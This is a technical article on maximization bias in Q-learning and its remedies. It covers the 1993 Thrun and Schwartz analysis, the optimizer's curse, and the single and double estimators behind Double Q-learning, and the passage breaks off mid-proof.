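# Maximization bias in Q-learning and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

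## Q-learning and the step that takes a maximum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of its basic methods, in his 1989 Cambridge thesis. A Q-learning program estimates how good each action is in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and it also uses the highest estimate to correct its other estimates. When the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate tends to be above the highest true value. This upward error is called maximization bias.

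The bias is harder to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed dataset, because the program cannot try an overrated action and see what reward follows. Many offline methods respond with pessimism. They lower the estimated values where there is little data to support them, then choose actions using the lowered values.

### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes the state s, takes an action a, receives a single number r as its reward, and arrives in a next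 state s′.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include everything from the past that still matters. In chess, for example, it has to include whether the king has moved, as well as the positions of the pieces, because a king that has moved can no longer castle.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

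A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. Its definition leads to an equation that links each value to the values one step later:

Q^π(s,a) = E[r + γ Q^π(s′,a′)]

Here E stands for the average over the random outcomes, and a′ is the action that π picks in s′. For the best possible policy, whose values carry a star, the next action is simply the one with the highest value:

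Q⋆(s,a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′,a′)]

This second formula is the Bellman optimality equation. If an agent knew Q⋆, it could look up the values for its current state and take the greedy action, meaning the one with the highest value. It would need no model of its surroundings and no planning ahead.

### The update

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known in advance, dynamic programming can solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning is for the case where they are unknown and the agent has only its experience. It starts with a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action, and after every step it changes one entry:

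Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The entry moves toward r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), which is called the bootstrap target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far it moves. The bracket, the target minus the current estimate, is the temporal-difference error. If s′ ends the episode, no future rewards remain, so the term with the maximum is zero.

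Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the rule to a chain of three states, S1, S2 and S3, ordered from top to bottom with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Moving down from S3 exits the chain and gives a reward of 1, while every other move gives 0. The example uses γ = 0.9 and α = 1 and starts every table entry at 0.

Suppose the agent is in S3 and moves down. It receives 1 and the episode ends, so the target is 1 + 0 = 1 and the update is

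Q(S3, down) ← 0 + 1 × [1 − 0] = 1.

In the next episode the agent moves down from S2 to S3 and receives 0. The table now holds 0 for moving up from S3 and 1 for moving down, so the maximum is 1 and the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9:

Q(S2, down) ← 0 + 1 × [0.9 − 0] = 0.9.

One episode later the same arithmetic gives S1 a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for moving down. Knowledge of the reward travels backward along the chain, one state at a time. Once the agent has also tried the upward moves often enough, the table settles at the exact optimal values:

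| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| S2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| S3 | 0.81 | 1 |

A step size of 1 works here because nothing in the chain is random. With α = 0.5, the first two updates would have given 0.5 and 0.225, and the agent would have needed many more visits. When rewards are noisy, though, a step size of 1 would replace each entry with the latest sample, while smaller steps average out the noise.

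The second update is an example of bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to correct another. The 0.9 came from the table's entry for S3, before the agent had collected any reward in that episode. Monte Carlo estimation instead waits for the episode to end and uses the rewards the agent received. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step, but an error in the value of S3 passes into the value of S2, and from there into S1.

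Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries in the table version converge to Q⋆ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each pair of state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Agents usually meet the second condition, or come close to meeting it, through ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some small fraction ε of the time and the greedy action otherwise.

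Overestimates therefore fade in the limit, at least when the values are stored in a table. The theorem does not guarantee accurate values after a finite amount of experience, and Watkins and Dayan remark that early in learning the values may not accurately reflect the policy they imply.

### Networks in place of tables

A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, because the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula Q(s,a; φ), usually a neural network, that has far fewer parameters φ than there are possible states. Training adjusts φ to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a; φ) and the bootstrap target. Because all states share the same parameters, each adjustment also changes the values of other states and actions, including actions the agent has never tried.

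Watkins and Dayan proved convergence only for look-up tables and noted that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a counterexample by Leemon Baird with seven states in which every reward is 0. The correct value is 0 everywhere and the formula can represent it exactly, yet bootstrapped updates on data from a different policy drive the parameters to infinity.

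Part of the trouble is that the target depends on the very parameters that training is changing; the textbook speaks of a network "chasing its own tail". A target network is a second copy of the network, with older parameters φ⁻, that supplies the value in the target:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′; φ⁻)

Programmers either refresh the copy at fixed intervals or move it slightly toward the main network at each step, for instance by setting each parameter to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the main network's value. This keeps the targets stable enough for the main network to approach them.

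A replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), from which the program draws random samples for training. The program can use each transition many times, and random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions, which would otherwise make training unstable. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, combined Q-learning with a replay buffer to train deep networks on video games from raw pixels. The team's 2015 version, the deep Q-network or DQN, added a target network and reached human-level scores on many Atari games.

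### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Q-learning can reuse old transitions because its target does not depend on what the agent did next. The related algorithm Sarsa uses the same update, but replaces the maximum with Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy producing the data, including its exploratory mistakes. Q-learning is an off-policy method, which Singh et al. (2000) describe as one that may update its estimates using hypothetical actions that the agent did not execute.

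The choice affects which route an agent learns in a common textbook exercise, where it crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so a random move sometimes sends the agent over. Sarsa's values account for the random moves, so the agent learns a longer route away from the edge. The agent earns more reward during training with Sarsa, but Q-learning's route is better once the agent stops exploring.

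Being off-policy still does not mean doing without new data. Levine and colleagues separate the cases by how the data arrive:

- In online reinforcement learning of the classic kind, the latest policy collects experience and the program uses it to update that same policy.
- In the usual off-policy arrangement, a replay buffer holds experience from the current policy and its predecessors, and each new policy adds more.
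- In offline reinforcement learning, some behavior policy, possibly unknown, has produced a dataset once and for all. The program trains on this dataset alone, and the learned policy meets the real environment only after training has ended.

Older papers call the offline case "batch reinforcement learning", which can be confused with the small batches of samples used in ordinary network training. Offline learning is appealing in medicine, one of the tutorial's examples, because hospitals have records of past treatments and their outcomes, and nobody would test a half-trained policy on patients.

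To turn Q-learning into an offline method, a programmer only has to fill the replay buffer with the dataset and set the number of new steps to zero. However, Levine and colleagues caution that not all off-policy methods are effective in this setting. Watkins and Dayan observed in 1992 that replaying old experience pulls the estimates toward the sample the agent happens to have. In the limit of endless replay, they wrote, the method computes the best actions for that sample instead of for the environment itself. An offline learner can't enlarge its sample as an online learner does.

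### Replacing the maximum with a second network

In an Atari game the maximum is easy to compute, because the network outputs one value for each joystick action and the program picks the largest. It is harder to compute for a robot arm. If the arm has seven joints and the programmer allows only ten levels of force at each, there are already ten million combinations to compare at every update, and real forces vary continuously.

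Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training a second network to find good actions. The critic is the network Q(s,a; φ) that estimates action values. The actor is a policy network π(s; θ), with its own parameters θ, which takes a state and outputs an action. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, is the standard reference for the deep-network version, known as DDPG. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) writes its central approximation as

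maxₐ Q(s,a) ≈ Q(s, π(s)).

Training alternates between the two networks. The critic's estimate moves toward the target r + γ Q(s′, π(s′; θ⁻); φ⁻), which uses the actor's action in place of Q-learning's maximum. The actor's parameters θ then change to raise Q(s, π(s; θ); φ), the critic's value for the actor's action. The program computes the gradient, which is how this value would change if the action shifted slightly, and adjusts θ to shift the action toward higher value. As *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, following this gradient leads to a local maximum, so the actor may settle on one action even when the critic gives another a higher value.

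Other versions use a policy that outputs action probabilities, and they average the critic's values over the actions it might take. In Levine and colleagues' general recipe, the actor's update takes states from the replay buffer but actions from the current policy. The critic must therefore estimate the value of any action the actor proposes, even if the buffer contains nothing like it. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

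### Selecting an action and supplying its value

The maximum in the Q-learning target does two things at once, which becomes visible when one writes it out in full, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, do:

maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) = Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′))

The inner expression, argmax, selects the action with the highest estimate, and the outer Q supplies that action's value from the same estimates. (Double Q-learning, a later method, uses a different set of estimates for each step.) In actor-critic methods, both steps still depend on the critic's estimates, even though the actor selects the action and the critic supplies its value. The actor is trained to maximize those estimates, so it tends to select actions that the critic overestimates, and their inflated values then enter the target.

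In the three-state chain, if the entry for moving up from S3 were mistakenly 1.2 instead of 0.81, it would be the maximum at S3, and Q(S2, down) would rise to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, more than the total reward available in the chain. If the same entry were too low, at 0.4, the maximum would still be the correct value of 1 for moving down, and Q(S2, down) would stay at 0.9.

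## 1993: the first analysis of overestimated action values

By 1993 researchers had proved that Q-learning converges when a table stores the values, but many who replaced the table with a neural network saw learning fail. Sometimes the network could not represent a sensible value function, but learning also failed in cases where it could. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many of these puzzling failures to a systematic overestimation of action values. They had seen such failures in their own work, which ranged from robot learning to chess.

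### Why errors that average zero raise the maximum

A function approximator generalizes from the examples it has seen, so its outputs contain errors. Thrun and Schwartz wrote the stored value of each action a′ in the next state s′ as a target value plus an error Y:

Q_approx(s′,a′) = Q_target(s′,a′) + Y(a′)

They assumed that each Y averages zero, so that no single action is overrated on average. The resulting error in the bootstrap target is

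Z = γ[maxₐ′ Q_approx(s′,a′) − maxₐ′ Q_target(s′,a′)].

The reward drops out because it appears in both versions of the target.

Z can average more than zero even though every Y averages zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5.

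The general rule, for estimates that are each correct on average, is

E[maxₐ Q(s,a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q(s,a)].

The proof compares the maximum estimate with the estimate for the truly best action. The maximum is never below that estimate, so its average is at least the estimate's average, which is the action's true value. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the two averages are equal exactly when every truly best action has the highest estimate with probability one. So when two actions tie for best and their errors are independent, any noise produces a bias.

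### How large the bias is

For a concrete figure, Thrun and Schwartz assumed that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. Suppose that all n actions in s′ have the same target value. The largest error is below x only if all n errors are, which has probability yⁿ, where y = (x + ε)/(2ε) measures how far up the interval x lies, from 0 to 1. The average of the largest error is then

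∫₀¹ (2εy − ε) n yⁿ⁻¹ dy = ε[2n/(n+1) − 1] = ε(n−1)/(n+1).

There is a shortcut to the same answer. On average, n random points cut an interval into n + 1 equal pieces, so the highest point lies n/(n+1) of the way up. Calling this average c, and restoring the discount factor from the target, gives the expected overestimation in one update:

E[Z] = γc, with c = ε(n−1)/(n+1).

The value of c is zero for one action, ε/3 for two, 2ε/3 for five and about 0.82ε for ten. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) derived the same formula in *Maxmin Q-learning* as a special case of a more general result.

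Under uniform noise, c can never exceed ε, but this limit is specific to that noise model. Van Hasselt cites a general upper bound that depends only on the variances of the errors. For n errors with the same standard deviation σ, the bound is σ√(n−1), which keeps growing as actions are added.

The expected overestimation always lies between 0 and γc, and is largest when all actions have equal value. It is zero when the best action's true value exceeds the others by more than 2ε. The error intervals then do not overlap, so the best action always has the highest estimate, and its error averages zero. The bias falls quickly as the gap grows. For two actions whose true values differ by d, the uniform model gives a bias of (2ε − d)³/(24ε²) before discounting, so a difference of only ε removes seven eighths of it.

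Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be close to its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where several small movements lead to about equally good places. They expected less in games, because a position often has few good moves. Experiments in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) showed the same pattern in a small environment with Gaussian noise, where more noise increased the bias and a large difference between the rewards reduced it. Equal action values remain a standard test case, and *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them in a proof about offline learning.

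When actions are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm in that state. The inflated maximum does harm one step earlier, when it enters the target for the previous action. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that even there, the policy would not suffer if every value rose by the same amount. Overestimation harms the policy when it changes the order of the values.

### When values stop rising toward the goal

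To find out when overestimation puts the values in the wrong order, Thrun and Schwartz considered a task without randomness in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and nothing before that. As in the three-state chain, the correct values along the best path are 1, γ, γ² and so on, counting back from the goal, so they should rise as the agent gets closer. If a distant state has a higher estimated value than a nearer one, the agent may prefer to move away from the goal.

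Suppose first that every update along the path adds the full expected overestimation. If one action has the learned value q, the action before it gets γ(q + c). The final action has the value 1, so the one before it gets γ(1 + c), and this stays at or below 1 only if

γ ≤ 1/(1 + c).

Each earlier difference between neighbors is γ times the next one and has the same sign, so this single condition covers a path of any length. With ε = 0.3 and n = 5, c = 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2, and the largest workable discount factor is 1/1.2 = 0.8333. The learned values on either side of that limit look like this:

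| Steps before the final action | Correct, γ = 0.8 | Learned, γ = 0.8 | Correct, γ = 0.95 | Learned, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 1.273 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.902 | 0.857 | 1.399 |

With γ = 0.8, the learned values are much too high but still increase toward the goal. With γ = 0.95, they increase away from the goal and, on a long enough path, approach γc/(1 − γ) = 3.8, although the total reward in the task is 1.

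The second case is stricter. Suppose the program has learned the whole path correctly except for the first action, L steps before the final one, and now overestimates that action by γc. The order survives only if the gap between the first two correct values is at least as large as the overestimate:

γ^(L−1) − γ^L ≥ γc.

With γ = 0.8 and c = 0.2, this fails at L = 3. The correct values are 0.64 for the nearer action and 0.512 for the farther one, a gap of 0.128. The overestimate of 0.16 exceeds that gap and raises the farther action to 0.672. The same discount factor did not cause a failure in the table above because the nearer values were inflated too, which left a larger margin. Thrun and Schwartz found it surprising that the better-trained learner was the worse case.

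A small γ doesn't solve the problem, since it makes the values far from the goal shrink until almost nothing separates them. For longer paths γ therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. With five actions, the workable ranges are:

| Path length L | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.833 | up to 0.938 | up to 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.276 to 0.724 | 0.072 to 0.928 | 0.035 to 0.965 |
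| 7 | none | 0.818 to 0.848 | 0.612 to 0.959 |
| 12 | none | none | 0.879 to 0.934 |
| 13 | none | none | none |

The range closes around γ = (L−2)/(L−1), the discount factor that tolerates the most error. Putting this value into the condition gives a limit on the error itself:

ε ≤ [(n+1)/(n−1)] × (L−2)^(L−2) / (L−1)^(L−1).

For paths of 60 steps with 5 actions, ε must be below 0.00943, less than one percent of the final reward. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to path length, falling from 0.065 at 10 steps to 0.0056 at 100 and 0.00055 at 1,000.

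### Independent errors and unfavorable cases

These figures are weaker than they may seem. Thrun and Schwartz compared average values, so a particular run may succeed outside the limits or fail inside them. They also assumed the largest possible overestimation, which requires that actions have equal values, so the limits hardly apply where one action is clearly best. Their theorems concern learning an optimal policy, although they thought the results carried over to learning a good approximation.

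The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend for a network whose outputs share parameters. If all the actions in a state had the same error, the maximum would have that error too, and it would average zero. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that such errors are generally dependent and that the effect on the bias is difficult to quantify. They suspected that overestimation would persist anyway, and that it would also occur in environments with randomness. Later work supported both suspicions, with a lower bound that does not require independence and with examples in which random rewards bias the values even when they are stored in a table.

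Their analysis also leaves out exploration, where a high estimate can help by leading the agent to try an action. Lan and colleagues built a small environment in which one of two opening moves leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. Ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest when those rewards were positive on average, but methods with less upward bias were faster when the average was negative.

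More recently, *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) split the errors in a Q-learning table into positive and negative parts and derived a guaranteed rate of decay for each. The guaranteed rate can be slower for the positive part because the maximum can select positive errors and pass them on. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so a given run may not show the difference, though Lee constructed examples that do.

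### The simulated robot

Thrun and Schwartz tested their predictions on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from arbitrary starting positions without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors gave the distance and direction of both. The robot could choose among five actions and received +1 for entering the goal region and −1 for a collision. Each action had its own function approximator, and the program replayed stored experience. Thrun and Schwartz tuned the settings of each type of approximator separately.

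They compared six types. One was instance-based, meaning that it stored examples and fitted a local polynomial to those near the current state. The other five were neural networks that differed in the functions computed by their units:

| Function approximator | Result |
|---|---|
| Instance-based, local polynomials | Best |
| Network with sigmoidal (S-shaped) units | Close behind |
| Network with radial basis hidden units and sigmoidal outputs | Close behind |
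| Network with radial basis hidden units and linear outputs | Mediocre, and only for a small range of γ |
| Network with sinusoidal units | No better than random |
| Network with radial basis units throughout | No better than random |

A radial basis unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point. For the instance-based method, they plotted learning curves at twelve discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98, averaged over eight runs and evaluated from twenty separate starting positions. This method performed best, but even it failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98.

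Among the less successful networks, those with linear outputs often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest final reward was 1. Repeated overestimation could produce errors of about that size, since the formula γc/(1 − γ) gives 9.8 when γ = 0.98 and c = 0.2.

That is good evidence that overestimation occurred, but weaker evidence about its cause. Thrun and Schwartz had no unbiased version of Q-learning for comparison, and bootstrapping with function approximation can also make values grow without limit for other reasons, as Baird's example with zero rewards later showed. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore mentioned the danger of taking the maximum alongside other examples of runaway errors. They also noted that modified versions of some of those examples had converged for Richard Sutton after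 he changed the approximator, the algorithm and the choice of training states, among other things.

The link to the discount factor has some later support. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, report preliminary results with neural networks in which γ, the step size and the reward signal all significantly influenced overestimation.

### Proposed remedies

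Thrun and Schwartz suggested several ways to limit the effects of overestimation. One was to use approximators whose memory can grow, such as the instance-based method, because their errors may approach zero as examples accumulate, while a network of fixed size will often keep some error. Another was to replace discounting with a fixed cost per step. The maximum would still be biased, but the differences between neighboring values, which help keep them in the right order, would stay the same at any distance from the goal instead of shrinking. A programmer who could estimate the overestimation in advance might also subtract it as a "pseudo-cost" on actions.

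They also recommended TD(λ), a method that mixes targets containing different numbers of observed rewards. A target with k rewards has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k maxₐ Q(s_k,a).

The rewards in a k-step target are observed, so they contain no overestimation, and the bias c of the maximum is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, a one-step target is too high by 0.18 on average and a five-step target by 0.118.

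Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2020), in *The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with the actor-critic method DDPG on simulated control tasks. All their multi-step versions outperformed the one-step version, whose poor results always coincided with extremely large value estimates. Targets that spanned more steps were also lower on average. In every version, however, the estimates rose sharply during the first few epochs of training, when the replay buffer covered few states and actions. Because the stored rewards come from older policies, multi-step targets built from a replay buffer can also be too low for a policy that has since improved.

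The 1993 proposal closest to later offline methods was to bias the approximator toward low predictions. An instance-based learner could predict low values wherever its examples are sparse, and adding artificial training points with low targets could have a similar effect on a network. Thrun and Schwartz noted that this approach makes overestimation less likely but underestimation more likely.

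## 2006 to 2013: selection bias and Double Q-learning

Thrun and Schwartz attributed the bias to the errors of a function approximator, but the same bias arises whenever anyone compares several options by imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, which ranks investments and other choices by their calculated value. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* applied the statistical argument to reinforcement learning and proposed a version of Q-learning with two tables of values.

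### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of several options. An option's true value is what a complete analysis would find with unlimited time and money. Even if each estimate is correct on average, a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse and the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

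*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their first example, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Normal errors have no upper limit, unlike the uniform errors in the 1993 analysis, so the disappointment grows without limit as options are added, though ever more slowly.

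Correlated errors change these figures. Positive correlation reduces the disappointment. It can arise when comparing several ways of developing an oil field, because the estimates may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. Negative correlation increases the disappointment. If two options are each worth 0 and one estimate is +1 whenever the other is −1, the highest estimate is always +1. With independent errors of the same size, it would average 0.5.

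Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in the simulation made the results wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error to them, and their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives new figures. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and it falls more slowly as Δ increases than they first reported. Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old figures.

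The old figures turn out to match a different quantity, the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. That is the maximization bias. The expected disappointment instead compares the highest estimate with the true value of the option chosen, which may not be the best one. At Δ = 1, the decision maker chooses the best option 73% of the time, and the occasional wrong choices cost 0.32 on average:

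| Separation Δ | Maximization bias | Average loss from choosing a worse option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes puts the two quantities in order. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

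The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, so the expected disappointment is at least as large as the maximization bias. The rest follows from the earlier proof that the maximization bias cannot be negative.

The distinction also applies to Q-learning. If an agent faced the three options at Δ = 1, then on average the maximum in its bootstrap target would exceed the optimal value by 0.22, and the agent would earn 0.54 less than its estimate if it then took the greedy action.

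### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that they described as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first specifies a prior distribution for how the true values are likely to vary and a second distribution for how accurate the estimates are. After making the estimates, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior distribution for each true value, then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest raw estimate.

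In the simplest case, the true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has an independent normal error with variance σ². The posterior mean is

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] (V − m).

This formula shrinks each estimate toward m, and it shrinks noisy estimates more. With m = 0 and τ² = 1, an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3 becomes 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 0.96. The second option is now the better choice. When all the errors have the same variance, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged and only lowers the value the decision maker should expect from the winner.

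Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average. A posterior mean is the average true value over all cases in which the study would have produced the same estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information about the errors.

This guarantee depends on the prior being correct. Suppose three options are all worth 0, but an analyst assumes m = 0 and τ² = 1, with an error variance of 1. The formula halves every estimate, which reduces the disappointment only from 0.85 to 0.42.

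Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get the distributions. One answer is a hierarchical model, which treats the mean and spread of the prior as unknown and estimates them from the options under comparison. Smith and Winkler used such a model, as did an overlapping paper a year later. A co-author of the later paper compares the two in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Even when the prior is estimated, the answer still depends on modeling choices. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis may be especially sensitive to the prior when selection is involved, and uses a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce the problem.

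Ben-Haim's own alternative does not require probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and works out how large the error in each option's estimate could be before the option's value falls below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error scale of 2 can tolerate an error of 1 times its scale, while an option with an estimate of 2.5 and an error scale of 1 can tolerate an error of 1.5 times its scale. The second option is more robust despite its lower estimate. The decision maker still has to choose the minimum and the error scales.

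### Single and double estimators

A Q-learning agent usually has no good prior for its action values. Van Hasselt looked for a correction that needs only the samples, and compared two ways to estimate the largest of several unknown means.

The single estimator averages the samples for each option and returns the highest average. Q-learning uses this method when it takes the maximum over its estimates for the next state. The double estimator randomly divides the samples into two sets, A and B, and averages each option's samples within each set. It selects the option a* with the highest average in A, then returns the average for a* in B.

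The errors in B are independent of the choice made with A. Whichever option A selects, B's estimate of it is therefore correct on average. If pⱼ is the probability that A selects option j, and μⱼ is that option's true value, the average result is

E[V_B(a*)] = Σⱼ pⱼ μⱼ ≤ maxⱼ μⱼ.

The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values being averaged. The double estimator therefore never overestimates on average, although it can on a particular set of samples. It underestimates on average exactly when A has some chance of selecting an option whose true value is below the maximum. If all the options have the same true value, the double estimator has no bias at any level of noise.

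In the table above, the average loss from choosing a worse option equals the size of the double estimator's downward bias if the averages in each set have unit-variance errors. At Δ = 1, the best option's true value is 1, while the double estimator averages 0.68 and a single estimator with the same noise averages 1.22. The single estimator could, however, use both sets of samples, which would reduce its noise and therefore its bias.

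### Why no estimator is unbiased for every problem

One estimator is biased upward and the other downward, and in the usual cases no estimator is always correct on average. Van Hasselt reviewed proofs of this in 2013. Blumenthal and Cohen had proved it for two normal distributions in 1968, and Dhariyal and colleagues extended the result in 1985 to any number of options and a broader class of distributions.

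Two options, one worth 0 and the other worth x, are enough to show why. The larger true value is 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, so its graph has a corner at x = 0. A reasonable estimator depends smoothly on the samples, and its average output changes smoothly with x. That average therefore can't equal the larger true value for every x.

This result does not contradict Smith and Winkler's guarantee. Their correction is right on average over the prior, so overestimates for some true values can offset underestimates for others. An unbiased estimator in van Hasselt's sense would have to be right on average for every possible set of true values.

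Van Hasselt also tested a Bayesian estimate of the larger of two success rates, using a uniform prior for each. Both true rates were 0.5, and each option had two samples. The Bayesian estimate averaged 0.658, slightly better than the plain maximum, which averages 22/32, or 0.688, over the 16 equally likely outcomes. The paper instead gives 21/32, or 0.656, for the plain maximum, which would make the Bayesian estimate slightly worse. The Bayesian estimate still has an upward bias of 0.158, partly because the larger of two rates drawn from a uniform prior averages 2/3. The prior's effect grows with the number of options.

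The double estimator is closely related to cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data to check a choice made with the rest. Van Hasselt compared several versions of cross-validation with the plain maximum by simulating the click rates of internet advertisements. In one experiment, 1,000 advertisements all had a true click rate of 50% and shared 100,000 visitors. The maximum overestimated the best rate by more than 15 percentage points, while cross-validation was unbiased because all the rates were equal.

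In a more realistic experiment, the true rates were spread evenly between 2% and 5%, and there were 300,000 visitors. With 30 advertisements, taking the maximum was the most accurate method. Even leave-one-out cross-validation, which makes each choice with all but one of the samples, had a larger bias. With 3,000 advertisements, each had far fewer visitors and many had nearly equal rates. Taking the maximum was then the least accurate method. Van Hasselt concluded that choosing a good estimator reliably requires knowing something about the options.

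In the 2013 paper, Van Hasselt briefly considers taking the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate, an idea close to the pessimism of later offline methods. He cautions that this might replace overestimation with underestimation, and that it is hard to know how wide the confidence intervals should be.

### Two tables instead of one

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the bootstrap target. The program keeps two tables of action values, Q_A and Q_B, and repeats these steps:

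1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables, for example by ε-greedy exploration on the average of their values. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Pick one of the two tables at random to update. Suppose it is Q_A.
3. Find the action with the highest value for s′ in that table: a* = argmaxₐ′ Q_A(s′,a′).
4. Take the value of a* from the other table and update the entry:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)].

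If the program picks Q_B in the second step, the two tables swap roles. The method needs twice the memory of Q-learning but about the same computation per step, because each transition updates only one table.

In the three-state chain, the mistaken value of 1.2 for moving up from S3 gave ordinary Q-learning a target of 1.08 for moving down from S2, when the correct target is 0.9. If Q_A contains the same mistake, Double Q-learning also selects the upward move, but takes its value from Q_B. If that value is 0.75, the target is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is too low.

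The proof for the double estimator does not apply exactly to Double Q-learning, because it requires independent errors and each table learns from targets that contain values from the other. Van Hasselt therefore needed a separate argument to show that both tables converge to Q⋆. The conditions for convergence are much like those for ordinary Q-learning, but every entry must be updated infinitely often in both tables, and the rewards need only have finite variance.

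The proof treats the update of Q_A as an ordinary Q-learning update with an extra term:

γ[Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s′,a*)].

Ordinary Q-learning converges, so it is enough to show that the tables become equal and the extra term vanishes. Let D = Q_B − Q_A be the difference between them, and let b* be the action with the highest value for s′ in Q_B. Because the program updates each table half the time, the expected change in D(s,a) is

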